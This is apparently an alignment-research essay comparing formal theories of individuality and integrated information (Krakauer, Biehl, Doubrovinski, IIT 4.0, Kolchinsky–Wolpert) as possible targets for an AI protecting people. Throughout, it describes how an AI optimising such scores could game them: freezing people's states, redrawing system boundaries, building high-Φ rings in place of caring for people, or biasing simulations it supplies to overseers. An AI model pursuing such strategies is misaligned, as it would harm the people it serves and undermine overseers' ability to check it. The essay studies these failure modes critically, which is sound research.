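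Using the organismal score as a target would be disastrous. Its upper limit is the system's entropy, and any system reaches that limit if its state never changes. A living brain is noisy and forgets, so it stays below the limit. An AI told to raise the scores of a fixed group of people could freeze each of them in whatever state they were in. Freezing them would also satisfy a constraint against lowering the score.

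### The boundary that keeps growing

To discover where an individual ends, Krakauer and colleagues propose in the 2014 preprint starting with a small system and moving variables into it from the environment as long as its score improves. They expect that adding an organism's metabolism to its motor system would improve the prediction of its behaviour, while adding a second individual's limbs would not.

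Their own algebra rules this out. Let X be the part of the environment that joins the system. The organismal score of the enlarged system is

I(S′,X′;S,X) = I(S′;S) + I(X′;S|S′) + I(S′,X′;X|S).

The last two terms are conditional mutual informations, which are never negative. If R is the rest of the environment, the colonial score behaves in the same way:

I(S′,X′;S,X|R) = I(S′;S|E) + I(S′,X′;X|R) + I(X′;S|R,X,S′).

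Enlarging the system can therefore raise either score but never lower it. Krakauer and colleagues concede in their 2020 paper that the scores "are not sufficient to detect the precise boundaries between individuals".

The example of the second individual's limbs is mistaken. Those limbs do not help to predict the original organism, but the formula scores prediction of the enlarged system, limbs included. If two people are independent of each other, their joint score is the sum of their separate scores, so the procedure would merge them and then add the next person. Environmental determination would not stop the merging. It can rise or fall as the boundary moves, but it must reach 0 once the system includes everything, because no environment is left. The whole universe is therefore the best individual by both criteria.

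Because a colony contains its ants, this result gives it a score at least as high as any ant's. Likewise, a state's score is at least as high as any citizen's. In a conflict between a group and one of its members, an AI that gave priority to the higher score would always side with the group, which few people would accept.

Krakauer and colleagues say that precise boundaries would require a penalty on system size, but they do not propose one. The choice of penalty would largely determine where the boundaries fall. Suppose it is 0.6 bits for each binary variable. Every bit on the frozen disk adds 1 bit and is included, while an isolated nerve cell that keeps its state nine steps in ten adds 0.53 bits and is excluded. A penalty does favour some kinds of cooperation. Two units that swap their bits at every step score 0 separately and 2 bits as a pair, so they are included only as a pair. But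 two frozen bits also score 2 bits as a pair, and no penalty based on size can distinguish the two pairs. Integrated information theory instead compares each whole with its parts and, under a rule called exclusion, keeps only the highest-scoring of any overlapping candidates.

If an AI that tried to raise the score could choose the system's boundary, it could succeed without doing anything to people, by counting more of the world as part of the system. If its overseers fixed the boundary in space, the AI could fill the space inside with memory chips, which reliably hold far more bits than a person does.

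### Patterns in a single history

In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani object to Krakauer's approach for a different reason. Mutual information is an average over everything that could happen, so it yields one division between agent and environment for all possible histories. But a bacterium that swims left occupies different places from one that swims right. They want a definition that can follow an organism as its molecules are replaced and as it moves, whatever choices it makes.

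Their candidates are patterns. A pattern assigns particular values to some variables at particular times and leaves the others open, in the way that a few frames of film might show one animal and mask out the background. Half a soap bubble exists only for a split second, so finding one half makes the other much more probable. Finding an arm does the same for the rest of a body, but hardly affects the odds of a rock nearby. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, turn this into a formula. For each way of cutting a pattern x into parts, they calculate

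log [ p(x) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ],

which is positive if the whole is more probable than it would be with independent parts. The pattern's score is the lowest value over all possible cuts, and the pattern is an entity if that value is above zero. Because the cuts run through time as well as space, an animal's earlier and later states count as parts of one thing under the same rule that joins its left and right halves.

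This improves on Krakauer's treatment of the frozen disk. The disk's bits are independent, so cutting it into single bits gives a value of 0, and the disk as a whole is not an entity. The test also stops boundaries from growing endlessly, because a pattern made up of a person and an unrelated stranger has a cut worth 0. However, each frozen bit passes the test by itself. Biehl and colleagues worked through an example of two independent bits that stay constant for three time steps. They found eight entities in each history, each confined to one of the two bits and with a value of 1 bit. Any two or more moments of one bit's history make up an entity, and these entities overlap. A single frozen bit would yield 1,013 of them over ten steps. An AI that used the test to find whom to protect would need another rule to decide which overlapping entities to count.

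The thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) also reports that when random disturbances hit both bits jointly, entities spanning both variables do exist, but score much lower than those within one variable.

The evidence that the method can follow a moving object is weak so far. Biehl and colleagues tested it on the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on or off according to their neighbours. On a grid of 16 cells, they looked for the best choice of 14 cells at each of three time steps. The best choice changed along with a moving pattern and scored 54.4. When they shifted the starting state down by one cell, the original choice scored only 39.8, while the choice shifted to match again scored 54.4. But 14 cells cover almost the whole grid, and to save computation they divided each pattern only into single cells. They call the results inconclusive for structures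 that matter to agents.

An AI that tried to maximize this score would produce rare and rigid objects. Biehl and colleagues prove that for a pattern of probability q, the value for a cut into n parts is at most −(n−1) log q, and that this maximum occurs when no part ever appears without the rest. The limit grows as q shrinks, so the highest-scoring object would be extremely improbable, with parts that never occur separately. People fit this description poorly because they lose hair, blood and sometimes limbs without ceasing to exist.

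Exact copies also cause a problem, because two bits that always match make each other more probable, so the pair counts as one entity even if neither bit affects the other. In *Which Structures Carry Information?*, van der Wijngaart stresses that a correlation establishes little. The composition of ancient ice depends on the past climate, so the two share information, but the ice neither sends nor copies anything. To find out whether two matching things are connected, someone has to change one and see whether the other changes.

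### Lineages and exact copies

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, November 2026) combines such changes with Kolmogorov complexity. The paper deals with cellular automata, which are grids like the Game of Life in which every cell follows a fixed local rule. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under Doubrovinski's direction.

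The basic object is a window, any finite set of cells at one time. A lineage is a sequence of windows, one per time step, that meets two conditions for some tolerance of k bits:

1. Continuity: given the rule and the times, at most k bits are enough to work out each window's contents from the previous window's, or the other way round. The contents may change completely over many steps, as long as they change slowly.
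2. Transmission: if someone replaces the contents of a window with something else, any later window in the sequence reveals what the replacement was, to within k bits. This must hold for at least three-quarters of all possible replacements, and a short program must be able to locate the later window.

Two windows are separated if, again for at least three-quarters of replacements, the later one contains at most k bits of information about what someone put into the earlier one. Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given time if a replacement in one affects the other, directly or through intermediaries. An individual splits when its lineages stop affecting one another, and two individuals merge when their lineages start to do so. Because the conditions refer to most replacements instead of one particular string, Doubrovinski can prove that they hold by counting. This avoids the obstacle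 that Chaitin's theorem poses to proving most claims about K.

This settles the case of the duplicate program under stated assumptions. Two running copies have the same contents, so K(x,x) barely exceeds K(x), and Krakauer's organismal score for a system containing both equals the score for one. By Doubrovinski's measure, the copies are two individuals if a change to one never reaches the other, but they would be one if they constantly synchronized their full memories. Two people in ordinary conversation would still count as two, because nearly all the information about a change to one could not be recovered from the other's later state.

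Doubrovinski proves that no analysis of the undisturbed record could do the same job, using two automata that produce identical histories from the same start. Both histories contain the same two copies of a string. In the first automaton, nothing ever passes between the copies. In the second, every cell also has a second component that moves steadily to the right. These components are all zero, so the record shows no movement, but altering the left-hand copy would send a signal to the right-hand one. Because the recorded histories are identical, any measure that depends only on them must give the same result for both automata.

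Distinguishing a second pair of automata requires measuring how much information reaches later regions, not just which regions affect which. The two automata again share a history, and a change to a moving pattern affects exactly the same later regions in both. One carries the change forward intact, while the other reduces the contents of each cell to a single bit.

### One parent, four offspring

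The main theorem is about the parity rule, under which a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are on now. Doubrovinski starts with an arbitrary pattern, the parent, in a square of side q on an otherwise empty grid. Four windows of the same size move away from the square, one in each direction, at one cell per step. At every step, each window contains enough information to reconstruct the parent. By step q, the windows are so far apart that a change in one can never reach another. From then on, each window holds an exact copy of the parent whenever the number of steps is a power of two.

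There is one individual at the start and four from step q onwards. A pattern 10 cells wide has split by step 10, and exact copies appear at steps 16, 32, 64 and so on. The count of four holds for tolerances from a small constant up to nearly q² bits, the full information content of the parent's square, so it does not depend on a precise choice of k. The proof applies to the four lineages that Doubrovinski selected. If all the lineages must instead be derived from the definition alone, the count of four remains a conjecture.

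The search for offspring needs extra conditions to exclude false ones. For example, half of the eastern copy combined with the opposite half of the western copy has the right size and determines the parent exactly. Doubrovinski excludes this combination by requiring a window to be connected, meaning that it cannot be split into parts that are unable to affect each other within one step. A further condition keeps windows close to the smallest possible size, because otherwise a huge window that happened to contain an offspring would count as one. This condition serves the purpose of the penalty that Krakauer and colleagues left unspecified, although the size of the initial window still sets the scale.

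A test for protection would also have to single out the parent's square, and nothing does so under the parity rule. Doubrovinski calls a window autonomous if changes inside it reach some later window in full, while changes in the ring of cells around it barely affect that later window. This is related to the Markov blanket, a statistical boundary between inside and outside. Under the parity rule, the effect of a change depends only on the shapes of the windows and the time between them, not on what the cells contain, so a square of empty space is exactly as autonomous as the parent. For a square of side 4, a ring one cell wide passes no information to the eastern window at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but up to 12 bits at other times.

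Doubrovinski suggests that preferred individuals would require membranes that repair themselves after damage, and lists constructing such a rule as an open problem. Repair may be hard to reconcile with transmission, though, because complete repair leaves no trace of what the damage was. An organism that is better at restoring itself may therefore do worse as a lineage. By contrast, a frozen disk keeps whatever someone writes to it, so it meets both conditions for a lineage, although the connectedness requirement would exclude it from a search for offspring if its bits do not interact.

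Testing for transmission also involves replacing a region's contents with arbitrary ones and checking whether the region would carry those forward too. For a human body, most possible rearrangements of its matter are not people. Nobody could run this test on a living person, so an overseer would have to simulate the replacements, and an AI that supplied the simulation could influence the result.

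### How the theories compare

Doubrovinski compares several theories on seven conditions. The table gives the entries for four of them. It uses the 2014 version of integrated information theory. Autopoiesis is the idea that a living thing is a network of processes that produces itself. A question mark means the verdict is undetermined. Doubrovinski calls the entries for rival theories provisional.

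| Condition | Doubrovinski | Krakauer and colleagues | Integrated information theory | Autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells exact copies apart | yes | ? | yes | ? |
| Follows an object while its contents change | yes | no | no | yes |
| Represents splitting and merging | yes | no | no | ? |
| Does not depend on how the system is encoded | yes, up to constants | partly | partly | ? |
| Uses both information and interventions | yes | no | yes | ? |
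| Applies to a single history | yes | no | partly | yes |
| Finds the relevant regions itself | yes, as a nested structure | partly | yes | yes |

Doubrovinski designed the definitions to meet these conditions, so the column of yeses is less impressive than it looks. At least one of the other entries is disputable. The table lists Krakauer's theory as unable to follow changing contents, since its formulas compare a fixed set of variables from one step to the next. But Biehl and colleagues credit the 2014 preprint with solving that problem, because an analyst could choose again at each step which variables to include. More importantly for an AI, none of the seven conditions requires a theory to include people or to leave out junk.

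All of Doubrovinski's results also assume a list of allowed interventions, here replacing the contents of any finite set of cells. Doubrovinski states that information alone cannot determine this list. If an analyst may re-encode the entire grid in any computable way, the history no longer divides into parts, and two copies cannot be told from one. A cellular automaton has natural cells to intervene on, but on a real computer the analyst can choose where to intervene. For example, an operating system may keep a single physical copy of data shared by two identical programs, and create a second only when one of the programs alters it. An analyst who changes the data through one program affects only that program and would count two individuals, while one who changes the memory chip directly affects both programs and may count one.

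Van der Wijngaart's method requires a similar choice. It is designed to find the structures that carry hereditary information without labeling genes or organisms beforehand, but the analyst must choose in advance which variables to record, at what resolution, and which interventions to allow. Once these are set, the method can work well. In a simulator where small programs copy themselves and mutate, van der Wijngaart replaced the newborn programs' code with code from others 30,422 times, and in 96.2% of cases the time until the first division followed the inserted code. The simulator's design had already determined what counted as a program's code. For a person or an AI system, someone would have to decide this first, and the decision could change how many individuals the method finds.

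## Integrated information: counting how far a whole exceeds its parts

Krakauer's formulas give the same score to a pair of bits that swap values at every step and a pair that never changes, although only the first pair interacts. Integrated information theory (IIT) distinguishes the two cases by cutting the connections within a system and measuring how much difference the cut makes. Giulio Tononi introduced it in 2004 as a theory of consciousness, and Tegmark later listed its measure among the quantities an AI might maximize.

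Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022). They start from properties that they believe every possible experience has. For example, an experience is a single whole with a definite extent. Someone who wakes up in bed sees the room in front of them, not just its left half, but doesn't see the wall behind their head. They turn each property into a condition on physical causes and effects, and hold that whatever meets all the conditions is conscious. If they are right, an AI could use the theory to work out where each individual ends and why that individual matters.

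### How the cuts work

The calculation starts from a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, that all update at once. The analyst puts the set into each of its possible states in turn and records the probability of every next state. States that never occur in practice count as much as common ones. The rest takes five steps:

1. Choose a candidate group of units and hold everything outside it in its present state.
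2. Find the next state that the group's present state, s, most strongly favours. For each possible next state t, calculate p(t|s) log₂ [p(t|s) / p(t)], where p(t) is the average probability of t over all present states, and pick the t with the highest value. A matching formula picks a past state.
3. Cut the group into parts by replacing the signals between them, in one direction or both, with random noise.
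4. Calculate the loss, p(t|s) log₂ [p(t|s) / p_cut(t|s)], where p_cut is the probability after the cut. Do the same for the past state and keep the smaller loss.
5. Repeat this for every possible cut, and find the one with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could affect. The loss at that cut is the group's system integrated information, φ_s.

In the swapping pair, the present state determines the next state. Cutting both connections makes each next bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability of the actual next state falls from 1 to 1/4 and φ_s is log₂ 4 = 2. (Cutting one direction loses 1 and affects one connection, which gives the same ratio of loss to connections cut, and the theory breaks ties in favour of the larger loss.) The two frozen bits have no connections between them, so cutting them apart changes nothing and φ_s is 0. A chain whose signals only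 run forwards also scores 0, because blocking the backward direction removes nothing.

The frozen random disk is therefore not an individual, for a better reason than under most of the earlier measures. Its bits do not affect each other, so the disk is at most a collection of single bits. Albantakis and colleagues allow a single unit to count as a minimal individual, which they call a monad.

### Exclusion

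Many overlapping groups can have a positive φ_s, but under the rule of exclusion only the group with the highest score counts. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three units, A, B and C. All three together score 0.13, A alone scores 0.06, and A and B together score 0.17, more than any other group that overlaps them. A and B therefore form an individual, or "complex", and the larger group does not exist as an individual. The analyst then removes that complex and repeats the search among the remaining units, until each unit belongs to exactly one complex. The highest score also determines whether the units should be atoms, neurons or groups of neurons, and whether a step should last a millisecond or a minute.

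Exclusion makes IIT attractive for deciding whom an AI should protect because it gives a list of separate individuals, so the AI would never have to weigh an ant against a colony that contains it. By contrast, Krakauer's boundaries grow until they take in the universe, and Biehl's test finds over a thousand overlapping entities in the short history of one frozen bit. In IIT, adding a loosely attached stranger to a group usually creates an easy place to cut, which lowers φ_s and stops the boundary from growing. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, accordingly conclude that neither a heap of sand nor a group of people is conscious.

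The list is too long to use, however. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that the rule fills all of space with complexes, nearly all of them "ontological dust" with almost no content. A flame and a rock would presumably both break up into this dust, and the AI would need a threshold to exclude it.

The complexes above the threshold would probably not be people either. Albantakis and colleagues suspect that the main complex in a human brain lies mostly in the posterior cortex, towards the back of the head. They model how this could happen with a network of six units that works as a whole, but in which four of the units have slightly more integrated information than all six together. The other two become part of the background. Similarly, much of a person's brain and the rest of their body would lie outside the individual that the AI had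 to protect. A programmer could tell the AI to protect any body that contains a complex, but would then need a separate definition of a body.

Sleep is a more serious problem. Albantakis and colleagues link the loss of consciousness early in the night to a temporary breakdown of effective connections between groups of cortical neurons. A theory of consciousness should give this result, but an AI that protected only large complexes would stop protecting people when they lost consciousness each night or during an operation. If the rule instead forbade the AI to lower anyone's φ_s, the AI could not allow anaesthesia. The obvious fix is to protect anyone who could regain a high score, but that requires a theory of which changes count as recovery rather than replacement.

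Exclusion also makes each person's status depend on their surroundings. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* gives the example of people at a workshop who communicate so intensely that the group becomes more integrated than its members. The group would then be conscious and its members would become "zombies". Ordinary conversation is very unlikely to integrate a group this much, but an AI that could connect brains directly might remove many people from the list of people it protects without damaging any neurons.

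The earlier proposal to protect the largest units of well-integrated computation prioritizes size over integration, unlike IIT, so it is less likely to pick out a piece of someone's cortex. Its author notes a possible connection with IIT but had not studied the theory closely. The size threshold rests on the argument that, because evolution is slow, the first species able to build self-improving AI should consist of individuals only just capable of it. Once such AI exists, the alignment problem changes completely, so any species that has to think about alignment should fall within a narrow band of computing power.

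To avoid excluding young children, the essay suggests setting the threshold low or counting the abilities that a child will predictably develop. Neither helps with the supercomputer, which is far above any threshold that an adult brain could pass. For that case, the essay offers only the hope that very capable machines will turn out to have good aims. It also gives no formula for "well-integrated", and IIT's formula counts some very strange things as individuals.

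### From φ_s to Φ

φ_s identifies which groups of units are individuals, and a second quantity, Φ, measures how much structure each individual has. For every subset of the complex, the analyst finds the units whose past and next states the subset, as a whole, constrains most strongly. If every way of cutting the subset's influence into parts loses something, the subset counts as a "distinction" and the loss is its score. Distinctions that constrain the same unit to be in the same state form a "relation", whose score cannot exceed that of its lowest-scoring distinction. Φ is the sum of the scores of all distinctions and relations, and IIT identifies it with the quantity of consciousness.

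The number of possible relations grows very quickly with the number of units. Six units have 63 non-empty subsets, so they can have up to 63 distinctions, which can be combined in about nine billion billion ways. Albantakis and colleagues compare several networks of six units. In one, each unit copies its neighbour around a loop. The loop is a complex with a φ_s of 1.74, but its Φ is only 7.65 because it has few distinctions and relations. Another network, a lattice with varied cross-connections, has 24 distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747.

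The limits on how large these numbers can get are mathematical and don't depend on whether IIT is right about consciousness. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, cite an earlier proof that the φ_s of N units cannot exceed N(N−1), the number of possible connections between them. They add their own upper bound for the relations, which grows roughly as N² × 2^(2^N). For 20 units, φ_s is at most 380, while the upper bound on Φ has more than 315,000 digits. No system reaches that bound, because subsets that share units cannot all reach their highest scores together. They expect dense, grid-like networks to come closest, and they conjecture that part of the human cortex is such a network.

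### A ring that never changes

*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) gives the first proof that a growing family of systems has a large Φ and that each system is more integrated than any of its own parts. The design is a ring of N units, each either on or off. At every step, a unit turns on if an odd number of units among itself and its next two clockwise neighbours are on. This rule is exclusive-or extended to three inputs.

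The first theorem covers every ring of eight or more units whose size is not divisible by 3. In any state, the ring is a complex, because its φ_s is at least 4 and every smaller group within it has a φ_s below 4. The proof works by counting. An exclusive-or unit that loses any of its inputs outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so for the all-ones state the loss from a cut equals the number of units that lose an input. The condition on size ensures that every state of the ring has exactly one predecessor, so the current state determines the previous state as well as the next.

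Mayeux then shows that cutting the ring into three arcs loses less per connection than any cut that damages three units or fewer, so the cut that determines φ_s must damage at least four units. Any smaller group has a gap where a unit is missing. A cut can remove all the inputs that an arc ending at the gap receives from the rest of the group while damaging only one unit, which keeps the smaller group's φ_s below 4.

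The second theorem is about Φ when every unit is on:

Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ / (2N × 2^N) − 1.

The symbol ⌊N²/8⌋ means N²/8 rounded down. By the formula, Φ is at least 8.8 for 13 units, more than 2.6 × 10⁷ for 20 and more than 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40. The bound grows this quickly because every run of three or more neighbouring units is a distinction. In a ring of 20, the proof uses 81 runs that all contain the same unit. Any selection of two or more of these runs is a relation, which gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ relations from that unit alone.

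AI language models wrote the formal proofs from Mayeux's plan, and the proof assistant Lean checked both theorems. Φ grows much more slowly than Mayeux had expected. Mayeux had expected two to a power that is itself exponential in N, but the only distinctions appear to be the runs and the whole ring, which are too few for such fast growth. Lean has not checked that there are no other distinctions, but exhaustive calculations confirm it for rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units.

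When every unit is on, each unit reads three ones, an odd number, and stays on, so the ring never changes. It looks as inert as the frozen disk and differs only in what would happen if someone switched a unit off. Albantakis and colleagues accept this kind of result. They write that a system at a fixed point is dynamically "dead" but may still be phenomenally "alive", and they compare its experience to the "pure presence" that some meditators report.

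The theorem's application to real hardware is limited because it compares the ring only with its own parts, assuming that nothing else exists and that whole gates are the units. In a physical ring, individual transistors or atoms might have higher integrated information than the ring. But IIT gives no general reason to expect this, and the design needs only simple, sparse wiring.

A threshold on computing power would not necessarily exclude the ring either. A million gates that update a billion times a second perform 10¹⁵ updates a second, which equals the alignment proposal's estimate for the brain. Each update is, however, far simpler than the arithmetic operations in that estimate. The ring would also pass the test that excludes corporations, because it has no members with conflicting aims. An AI whose target was Φ itself would have good reason to build rings or lattices instead of looking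 after people.

### The dispute over grids

Before IIT 4.0, Aaronson objected in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that simple circuits score too highly under an earlier definition of Φ. That version measured only resistance to cutting, as φ_s does now. The calculation for each division of a system into A and B was to randomize the inputs from A, measure the resulting entropy in B's outputs, and add the result for the opposite direction.

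Aaronson, a computer scientist, considered a device that multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix. With the right matrix, the device evaluates a polynomial at n points, the same mathematics used to correct errors on CDs and DVDs. Each part of the output then depends on each part of the input as strongly as possible. Aaronson calculated that a version of the device with about 10¹⁴ numbers would have a Φ above any plausible upper limit for the human brain. Sparse circuits, in which each output depends on only a few inputs, can also have a high Φ.

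A detail of the calculation suggests that the definition was fragile. With the original matrix, every division of the device was equally weak in relative terms, so Φ had no definite value. Aaronson solved this by repeating rows of the matrix, which halved the flow of information across one division and made it the weakest. Because that division split the device into two large halves, the total flow across it was still enormous, so he obtained a huge Φ by making the device less integrated. The tie-breaking rule in IIT 4.0 removes the ambiguity, but Φ is still the total for a division chosen by its relative value.

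Tononi replied by accepting the conclusion and extending it. He wrote that even a flat square grid of exclusive-or gates would be conscious, and that common sense is no better a guide here than it was to whether the sun goes round the earth. He argued that a theory should be tested against facts about the brain, such as the cerebellum contributing almost nothing to human consciousness. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, but it lacks sideways connections between its basic modules, so IIT predicts a low score. Tononi also argued that looking at a blank wall is a rich experience, full of places and distances, and that a grid has the right structure to produce it.

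Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, compares this to a thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. People would reject the thermometer's reading, because "hot" means whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Clear cases give the word its meaning, and a definition has to fit them before anyone can trust it on hard cases such as fetuses or coma patients. Aaronson also finds the argument about the cerebellum inconsistent. If intuition cannot show that a grid is unconscious, it cannot show that the cerebellum is unconscious either, since the cerebellum might have an experience that nobody can report. Virgil Griffith, who had published on integrated information, defended the theory's conclusions by appealing to its axioms. Aaronson, in *Integrated Information Theory*, replied that these examples were supposed to test the axioms.

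Aaronson has the stronger argument, at least where an AI must act on the result. Scientists can keep a surprising theory while they wait for evidence, as astronomers did with Copernicus's. An AI dividing resources between people and grids could not wait, and no observation of a grid would show whether it had made a mistake.

The exchange also shows that a system's Φ can depend heavily on the version of the formula. Aaronson noted that gates in a single line would have a tiny Φ however many there were. A ring is just as easy to cut as a line, so it too would have scored low. The current definition, IIT 4.0, adds up relations instead, which gives Mayeux's ring of 40 gates a Φ above 10⁴⁶. An AI built to protect things with a high Φ would therefore guard this ring if it used IIT 4.0, but would have ignored it under the definition used in 2014.

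Barrett and colleagues, who include the neuroscientist Anil Seth, defend IIT differently, arguing that a high Φ need not mean "more consciousness". Φ describes a single moment, and they suggest describing a system's overall state by at least three quantities: the average Φ over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex their structure is. An inactive grid has a high Φ but no variation, and its structure is that of empty space. They conclude that it has only a minimal form of consciousness, however large it gets.

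The same reply would cover Mayeux's motionless ring. It makes IIT more believable but gives up the single number that made the theory attractive to an AI's designers, who would now have to decide how to weigh the three quantities. It may also fail to exclude grids. A ring that starts in almost any state other than all on or all off keeps changing, and by the first theorem it is an individual in each of those states. We don't know how high its Φ would be, because the second theorem covers only the all-ones state. The reply would also give a lower score to a person deep in meditation, or simply staring at a wall, because their state varies too little.

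None of these quantities measures welfare. One reader of Aaronson's post suggested that a grid that experiences only blank space has no moral claim on anyone, because it can't suffer. Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT could ever capture the capacity for suffering. An AI that kept everyone's Φ high would therefore have no Φ-based reason to prefer a happy person to one in agony.

### What brain stimulation can show

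To check Φ, an overseer would have to calculate it, and exact calculations become impractical at about a dozen units. Better computers would not be enough, because Barrett and colleagues find that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems. The formulas require the probability of the next state given only the present one, which many descriptions of a system do not supply. A photograph of a swinging pendulum, for example, shows where the weight is but not which way it is moving, so predicting the next photograph requires an earlier one as well. In models of the brain, the next state usually depends on earlier states too.

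Exclusion requires comparing all possible descriptions to find the one with the highest score, so an analyst cannot choose only those without memory. A single description with memory leaves the result undefined. The formulas also give equal weight to every possible state, which is meaningless for a quantity that varies continuously without fixed limits, such as a neuron's voltage. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. The published values are all for small models.

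The best evidence for IIT comes from a cruder measure, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers stimulate a person's cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the response with scalp electrodes, and score how varied it is. In awake people, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays near the point of stimulation and looks much the same at every electrode. Doctors also use PCI to look for signs of consciousness in unresponsive patients with brain injuries. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi call such proxies the most sensitive and specific test available for these patients.

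This is a substantial achievement, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have developed PCI without some version of IIT. But they insist that PCI is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation. An approximation has a limited error, as when engineers use Newton's theory of gravity to predict a rocket's path. PCI's error has no such limit because Φ has no defined value in a brain. Other proxies for Φ often move in opposite directions when researchers change the same setting in a model. The PCI results are also compatible with a weaker theory, in which integration merely accompanies consciousness in human brains, and arguably with rivals such as global neuronal workspace theory, which ties consciousness to information available throughout the brain.

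PCI could help an AI judge whether an unresponsive human patient is conscious. Researchers can calibrate it on people because most can say afterwards whether they were awake. Researchers have no comparable way to calibrate it for a grid or a computer chip, where an AI would most need a general theory.

### Same behaviour, different wiring

Φ does not depend on what a system does, which would be uncomfortable even if we could measure Φ perfectly. Albantakis and colleagues demonstrate this with three circuits that could control a tollbooth by counting eight coins and then opening the gate. Each has three binary units, and all three go through the same cycle of eight internal states, so a driver could not tell them apart. The first two circuits both have a φ_s of 2, but Φ is 21.01 in the first and only 3.64 in the second. In the third, signals run only one way between some of the units, so φ_s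 is 0 and the circuit splits into two smaller complexes.

The unfolding argument turns this into a general objection. Hoel (2026) explains in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that a network with feedback loops can be "unfolded" into one whose signals only run forwards, with the same outputs for the same inputs. The first network may have high integrated information, but the second has none. Scientists infer what people experience mostly from their speech and behavior, and both networks would produce the same speech and behavior. A theory on which only one of them is conscious therefore contradicts the evidence researchers would normally use to test it.

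Hoel and Johannes Kleiner had extended the argument to any replacement that preserves behaviour, including a giant table that lists a response to every input. A theory fails the test if its conclusion about consciousness changes with the replacement, but if its conclusion depends only on behaviour, it is trivial because no test could prove it wrong. Hoel now argues that large language models are so close to such replacements that any theory on which they are conscious would either fail the test or be trivial. He thinks a theory based on continual learning might avoid both problems for humans, since a fixed network cannot stand in for one that keeps changing as it learns.

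A defender of IIT can reject the premise that identical behaviour is equally good evidence in both cases. Albantakis and colleagues openly reject it, holding that the tollbooth circuits do the same things but differ in what they are. This position is consistent, and the unfolding argument does not disprove it. But it makes an AI difficult to oversee, because nothing an excluded being said or did could count as evidence that the AI had wrongly excluded it.

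The consequences are largest for ordinary computers. Tononi and Koch write that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". Albantakis and colleagues say the same of computers with artificial general intelligence, because of how the machines are physically built. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect such hardware to break up into small complexes, each with a trivial Φ, whatever software it runs. Two identical copies of a program would therefore not count as individuals, either together or separately. If the same program ran on a chip with dense feedback between its physical parts, those parts could in principle form a large complex.

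An AI that used IIT to decide whom to protect would not protect simulated people on ordinary computers. This would avoid a great waste if IIT is correct, since the simulations would not be conscious, but if IIT is wrong, the AI could delete millions of people without counting it as a loss. It might even have a reason to encourage people to move into such simulations, because it would no longer have to protect anyone who did. They would still talk, work and ask for help as before, but under IIT this behavior would not be evidence that they were conscious.

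## Information a system needs in order to persist

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. A bird may remember both where it hid its food and what colour the leaves were, but only the first memory helps it survive the winter. This measure depends on what information does for the system, whereas Φ in integrated information theory depends on how the system's parts are connected and can therefore differ between circuits that behave identically.

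Earlier definitions of meaningful information relied on a system's evolutionary history or on a goal that an outsider assigned to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition that would also apply to a rock, a hurricane or a newly designed organism.

### Scrambling what a system knows

The analyst divides the world into a system, X, and its environment, Y, then chooses a time horizon, τ, and a probability distribution over their starting states. The calculation has four steps:

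1. Choose a viability function, V, which scores how well the system is keeping itself in existence at time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, −H(X_τ).
2. Run the dynamics from the actual starting distribution and calculate V.
3. Scramble the correlations between system and environment, and run the same dynamics again. A full scramble pairs each system with surroundings drawn at random, so p(x,y) becomes p(x)p(y). A partial scramble merges some states of the environment, so that the system's state no longer distinguishes between them.
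4. Compare the results.

They chose negative entropy because there are far more ways to be dead than alive. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. A system whose state is very uncertain is therefore unlikely to be alive.

The **value of information** is the viability lost in a full scramble:

ΔV = V_actual − V_scrambled = H_scrambled(X_τ) − H_actual(X_τ).

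The **amount of semantic information** is the smallest mutual information, I(X₀;Y₀), that a partial scramble can leave without changing V. The **semantic content** of a system's state x is p_opt(y|x), the probability of each state y of the environment given x, under the scramble that reaches this minimum. For information that a system acquires over time, the scramble reduces I(X_{t+1};Y_t|X_t) instead, which Krakauer and colleagues call environmental determination.

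A rock scores close to 0, because swapping rocks between fields does not make them crumble faster. The frozen random disk scores 0 for the same reason. Food-caching birds score highly, because a bird moved to a randomly chosen forest cannot find the food it stored.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert model five places in a row, one of which contains food. An agent starts in the middle, moves towards an internal target, eats any food within one place of itself, and dies if it has not eaten by the fifth step. At first the target always matches the food's location, so the agent has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about that location. But food in any of the three middle places is already within reach, so the agent only needs to distinguish "far left", "far right" and "near". This distinction takes 1.37 bits, the amount of semantic information. If the target is the second place, its semantic content is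 that the food is equally likely to be in the second, third or fourth.

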